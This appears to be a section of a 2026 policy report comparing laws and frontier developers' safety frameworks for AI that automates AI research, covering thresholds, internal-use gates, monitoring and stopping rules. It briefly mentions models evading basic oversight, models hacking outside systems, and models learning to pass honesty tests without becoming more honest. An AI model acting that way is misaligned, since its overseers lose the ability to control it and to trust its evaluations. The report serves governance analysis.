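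The United States has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline helps only if companies tell their governments about incidents, and neither California nor New York requires them to report a near miss.

### Proposals for federal law

Amodei's November essay outlines five principles for possible federal legislation. The table compares them with existing requirements in state law and the commitments in the White House Accord.

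| Amodei's principle | State law | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | A published framework, and summaries of risks from internal use | Internal monitoring of capabilities and alignment |
| Testing and auditing | A description of how the company uses outside assessors, but no required audit | An outside assessment of the controls |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | An outside evaluator, with no promise of employee-like access |
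| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pacing the frontier | Nothing | Nothing |

A federal law with only the first two principles would mostly extend and strengthen existing duties. The speed limits, which include the legal waiting period, would be the first American rules aimed at the self-improvement loop. They would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, as the company wants.

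OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI's ability that would depend on an agreement among labs. Such an agreement could start sooner than a law and change more easily as measurements improve. But a law would bind companies that refuse to join, and it would let a regulator inspect them. An agreement would suit limits that nobody yet knows how to define, but it is a poor substitute for a law requiring companies to admit inspectors.

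### Demands for limits, and the case against new rules

Several civil society groups want governments to restrict self-improvement now. On September 24, during the UN General Assembly, three organisations published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges countries to limit self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, made a similar demand in its response to the heads of state. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) argues that countries should press companies to limit self-improvement immediately and until research has made it safe, and attributes the same position to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk.

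Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and opposes any law that would shield AI companies from liability. The verification hardware is the more practical request, because inspectors could use it to enforce a cap on computing power for AI research. A legal limit on "self-improvement" would first have to define the term. A definition that covered only systems that build their successors without people would restrict nothing that companies admit to doing today, while one that covered all research with AI help would stop most work at the leading labs.

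The Trump administration opposes new rules. Vice President JD Vance would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump has promised not to "stifle" the technology and thinks companies should police themselves. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offered a commercial reason to expect that they will: safety is how a company earns trust.

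Huang's argument works reasonably well for products, because customers can leave a company whose model harms them, but they can't judge a model they never see. Self-policing also had a poor record by the time of the accord. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

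A better argument against detailed rules is that nobody knows yet what to put in them. Anthropic and METR had access to the same models and still found it hard to say whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. A numerical limit that Congress set in 2026 could be wrong within a year, and California's lawmakers evidently worried about this when they ordered an annual review of their definitions. This argument applies only to fixed technical limits. It doesn't count against requiring companies to report incidents, admit inspectors or protect staff who speak up, because those duties don't depend on an exact measure of acceleration.

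### What the law leaves to the developer

For now, a large developer in California must publish a framework and follow it, address catastrophic risks from internal use, send summaries of its assessments to the state, and report a narrow set of incidents. It must also protect safety staff who raise concerns, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. From January, New York will add a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a regulator that can write further rules.

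The developer still decides which research AI may do, who approves it, how to measure acceleration and where to set the thresholds. It also chooses which tests a model must pass before joining the research, how much of the model's activity to monitor, and when to stop or restart. A company could let AI agents design, train and approve a successor without breaking either state law, as long as it published how it manages the risks, followed the practices it described and made the required reports.

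## How far developers' published frameworks cover these parts

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so much of what anyone can enforce depends on how these documents are worded. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, five large developers have published one: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The newest versions available in December 2026 appear to date from February (Microsoft), April 7 (Meta), April 17 (Google DeepMind) and June 30 (xAI). Amazon's is undated, but METR (2025) listed it in a comparison that March.

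### Where the thresholds lie

Four of the five frameworks set a threshold for AI that does AI research: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. xAI's framework (2026) sets no such threshold. It lists loss of control among its four main risks but doesn't mention AI that improves AI.

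| Developer | Threshold | What becomes due |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has sped up AI development so that progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Security at about RAND's level 3, and a safety case before high-risk internal use or outside release |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | The same, with security at about level 4 |
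| Meta | AI does the research tasks of a senior research engineer by itself, or progress accelerates substantially | A safety case and further analysis, which decide whether the model is High or Critical |
| Microsoft, High | AI does several days' worth of varied work by itself, or most coding at expert level | Security against most criminal groups and insiders, and safeguards that lower the rating to medium |
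| Microsoft, Critical | AI fully automates AI research at a fraction of the labour cost and greatly accelerates it | The same, with the highest level of security |
| Amazon | AI replaces researchers and fully automates the making of models that pose severe risks | A report to senior leaders, and safeguards before public release |

Microsoft's High level gives the earliest warning, because a model can do several days of ordinary work long before it can run a research programme. Amazon's threshold is the hardest to reach. A model that did 95% of the research under human direction would not meet it, nor would one that automated all the research but produced harmless successors.

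Small differences in wording matter too. If AI could replace all of a company's researchers at three times their cost, it would pass Anthropic's replacement test, which allows up to five times the cost, but probably not Google DeepMind's.

Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially". Meta uses the same word but explains how it would recognise such an acceleration. In several fields, such as mathematics and agentic tasks, a model would have to saturate a benchmark (score about as high as the test allows) within six months of the benchmark's publication. This would have to happen with at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months.

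Outsiders can check Meta's measure against public scores, which is an advantage over a private estimate. But the measure depends as much on benchmark writers as on AI. If they respond to faster progress with much harder tests, models will need more than six months to saturate them, and the measure won't detect the acceleration. It can also be slow. If the second benchmark comes out 18 months after the first and takes six months to saturate, two years will have passed since the first came out.

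Google DeepMind may instead consult its own records of how much AI speeds up its research. It reasons that outsiders might try harder than its testers to get a model to help with a weapon, but nobody will try harder than the company itself to speed up its AI research. This argument is sensible, and it means the best evidence about the threshold is inside the company, which doesn't promise to publish any of it.

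### When the safeguards are not ready

Microsoft gives the plainest answer. If it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it has methods that can.

Microsoft's rule fits AI research badly, however. After adding safeguards, the company retests the model to make sure its capabilities rate no higher than medium. Training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons can achieve this, but in AI research the company wants the ability that the rating measures. A model good enough to do the research therefore can't pass unless Microsoft disables the skill it built the model for or reads its own rule loosely. Most of the safeguards Microsoft lists, such as refusals, guidance for customers and phased release, concern other people's use of the model.

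In April 2026, Meta changed its instruction for a Critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Development may continue only once Meta has finished its risk assessment and confirmed that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also widened the definition of Critical, changing the main standard from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" when announcing it, which is true of the trigger, since more models will meet it, but not of the response, which is now milder.

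Meta also promises, without qualification, stricter protection for the weights of High models. For Critical models, whose theft would do the most harm, it promises this only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

Google DeepMind lets training continue after a model reaches either threshold, as long as security is adequate. It may judge its security adequate if that security matches what protects similar models elsewhere. If two companies followed this rule, each could cite the other's security and neither would have to improve. For the automation threshold, Google DeepMind adds that the whole industry has to adopt level 4, much as Anthropic does in its recommendations.

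Amazon promises only to withhold the model from the public. xAI will proceed with developing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", but it does not define an unacceptable level of risk. It "may" also temporarily shut down a system that is making some harm more likely. xAI (2025) announced quantitative thresholds in the previous version of its framework, but the June version has none.

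### Use inside the company

Google DeepMind has the strongest rule on internal use. It defines automating AI research as a "high-risk internal deployment". A model that has reached a research threshold may not do this work until a governance body has accepted a safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

Google DeepMind sets an earlier level for models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that they could undermine human control. Once a model reaches this level, the company periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use, and adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it judges the risk unacceptable without them.

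Google DeepMind can apply its research rule only if it knows that a model has reached the threshold, but the only fixed deadline for fully testing a new model is its first release outside Google. The company may test sooner, and it sets alert levels below each threshold to warn that a later model could cross it. Still, a new model could spend months automating research before the test that should have led the company to keep it out of that work.

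Meta counts use by its own staff as a form of deployment, so its requirement to validate safeguards before deployment may cover internal use. But it says some requirements don't apply to every form of deployment, and it doesn't specify whether this one does. It also promises to regularly assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate".

Meta lists losing the ability to evaluate AI before deployment as a catastrophic outcome, which could happen if new capabilities appear faster than the company can test them. None of the other four developers names this danger as directly, but Meta's tests for it are less impressive than its description of it. A model qualifies for closer study if it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours. Meta's example pass marks include at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty,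 and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the second score counts misaligned behaviour, a model could misbehave in half the cases and still pass.

Microsoft and Amazon have no separate rules for internal use. Microsoft does screen its most advanced models during and after pre-training, after post-training, before deployment and then every six months. Amazon designs its safeguards to stop people from drawing out a dangerous ability after release, so they don't cover a model that Amazon's own researchers use to build the next one.

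The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, none of which has published a framework. They therefore have no public threshold for AI research, list of safeguards required when it is reached, or rule on internal use. The institute credits Z.ai with some measures against threats from internal deployment, and Alibaba with dividing safety work between its model and security teams. It attributes the companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, and calls leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

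### What the frameworks cover

The table below marks how firmly each developer has committed itself on the seven parts of a plan:

- *Binding*: the company states without qualification that it will take or avoid a specific step, and someone with its internal records could check whether it did.
- *Aim*: the company states an intention, or a promise with an escape clause such as "may", "as appropriate" or an undefined "acceptable" risk.
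- *Practice*: the company describes what it does without promising to continue.
- *Absent*: the company has nothing on this part, or only a rule about releasing models to the public.

The marks cover frameworks and the regular reports and goals that belong to them. They leave out essays, blog posts and investor documents, because a company can abandon what it wrote there without changing its framework. Each mark is based on the firmest provision that applies, and on the weaker reading if the wording allows two. "Binding" does not mean that a court would enforce the promise.

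| Developer | Permitted work and human approval | Measurement | Thresholds | Gates before internal use | Monitoring | Stopping and restarting | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Absent | Practice | Aim | Practice | Aim | Aim | Binding |
| OpenAI | Absent | Absent | Binding | Binding | Aim | Binding | Binding |
| Google DeepMind | Absent | Aim | Binding | Binding | Aim | Aim | Practice |
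| Meta | Absent | Aim | Binding | Aim | Aim | Binding | Binding |
| Microsoft | Absent | Absent | Binding | Absent | Absent | Binding | Binding |
| Amazon | Absent | Absent | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding |
| xAI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Aim | Practice | Aim | Practice |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

No developer's framework specifies which research AI may do and which decisions people keep. This is the largest gap, because it leaves each company free to hand its research over to AI step by step without breaking any promise.

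The measurement column has no binding entry either, although five companies have firm thresholds. A company that hasn't promised to measure how much AI accelerates its research may never find out that it has crossed an acceleration threshold. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, depends on how long a generation of progress takes, but the company's framework doesn't assign anyone to track this.

OpenAI's gate before internal use comes from its rules on cyberattacks, so it covers a research model only if that model is also good at hacking. Anthropic's promise to delay development is marked as an aim because it depends on a lead over rivals, which nobody could confirm from Anthropic's own records. Its threshold is also marked as an aim because most of what it triggers is plans without deadlines. Anthropic publishes more about what it does than any other company in the table, so its single binding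 mark reflects how it words its promises rather than a lack of action.

An arrangement can also be marked binding and still be weak. Meta names its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the two people responsible. But under the reporting protocol it is developing, every employee complaint about the framework ultimately reaches both of them, even if it is about one of them. Microsoft leaves the final decision to its "Executive Officers" or their delegates. Google DeepMind covers governance in one paragraph that names no post or committee. A review on the Frontier Risk blog, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement overall, but with a thin governance section and little external accountability.

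### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The experts graded each company against absolute standards, not against the other companies. The table shows each company's overall grade and score, where an A is worth 4.0, and its grades in the three domains closest to a plan for self-improvement.

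| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
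| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

For safety frameworks, the experts considered how a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds with set responses, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. Existential safety, which includes monitoring and controlling models in internal use, was the weakest domain across the industry.

The Future of Life Institute says even the fuller frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. It recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before broad use begins and stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of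 the executives. It also found that xAI had published no data on AI research abilities and had no procedure linking its thresholds to deployment decisions.

The grades use evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so they don't reflect the Hugging Face incident, xAI's current framework or Anthropic's July revision. They also exclude Microsoft and Amazon. The experts weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice.

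Anthropic can rank first with only one binding mark in the coverage table because the experts gave credit for detail, research and transparency as well as for firm promises. The grades are a better guide to which company takes the most care than to what a company has promised to do under pressure, which is easier to judge from the wording of its framework.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks without grading them. It describes the components they share, such as capability thresholds and the security of model weights. The comparison helps show what a framework leaves out, but the same component can differ greatly between companies. For example, Amazon and OpenAI both have a threshold for fully automated AI research, but only OpenAI's requires the company to halt development.

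### Flexible or fixed promises

Critics conclude that such flexible frameworks don't constrain the companies that adopt them. A company that defines the threshold in words, judges for itself whether a model has crossed it and then chooses the safeguards can justify almost any decision. The Future of Life Institute therefore wants thresholds that anyone can measure, with set consequences for crossing them.

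Developers argue that fixed lists of controls become outdated. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the science of assessing these risks is young and because models and their uses differ. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) adds that the company rebuilt its internal standard so that its requirements could adapt more readily to new capabilities. Google DeepMind argues that it can't always foresee which safeguards will suit models beyond today's frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches a threshold. Meta ties its thresholds to catastrophic outcomes because these change more slowly than model capabilities.

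The developers are right that numbers go out of date, but this is riskier for some numbers than for others. As models improve, all of them will pass Meta's two-hour checkpoint. The only consequence is that Meta will have to study every new model closely, which it should probably do anyway. Setting a permanent pass mark on an honesty test is riskier, because models may learn to score well without becoming more honest. So a company can safely leave a number unchanged if reaching it only leads to more scrutiny, but it should keep reviewing any number it uses to grant permission.

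Microsoft also has a firm rule that allows its tests to change. It uses a benchmark for early warning only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. Once models score too high, Microsoft has to replace the benchmark, but the rule stays the same. A company could set a similar rule for its gates by promising that no model will join the research until it has passed the current tests, and by publishing how each new test compares with the one it replaces.

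The case for flexibility is much weaker for the rest of a plan. Google DeepMind could name the body that accepts a safety case without waiting for better science, and Amazon could decide today whether its rules cover internal use. Developers could also decide now who measures acceleration, when the result is due and what happens if it is late. The frameworks are often vaguest about these choices, which concern how a company runs itself.

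Some evidence suggests that firm promises affect what companies do. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because its framework required it to, whereas Anthropic did not halt any work when it reached its own threshold in November. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, and OpenAI had other reasons for caution because it had just had a serious incident. But the cases are consistent with the critics' view that a threshold needs a definite consequence.

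A company can change even a definite consequence by revising its framework, as Meta did when it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". A notice period for changes that weaken a framework would help, as long as companies could still replace an outdated benchmark quickly.
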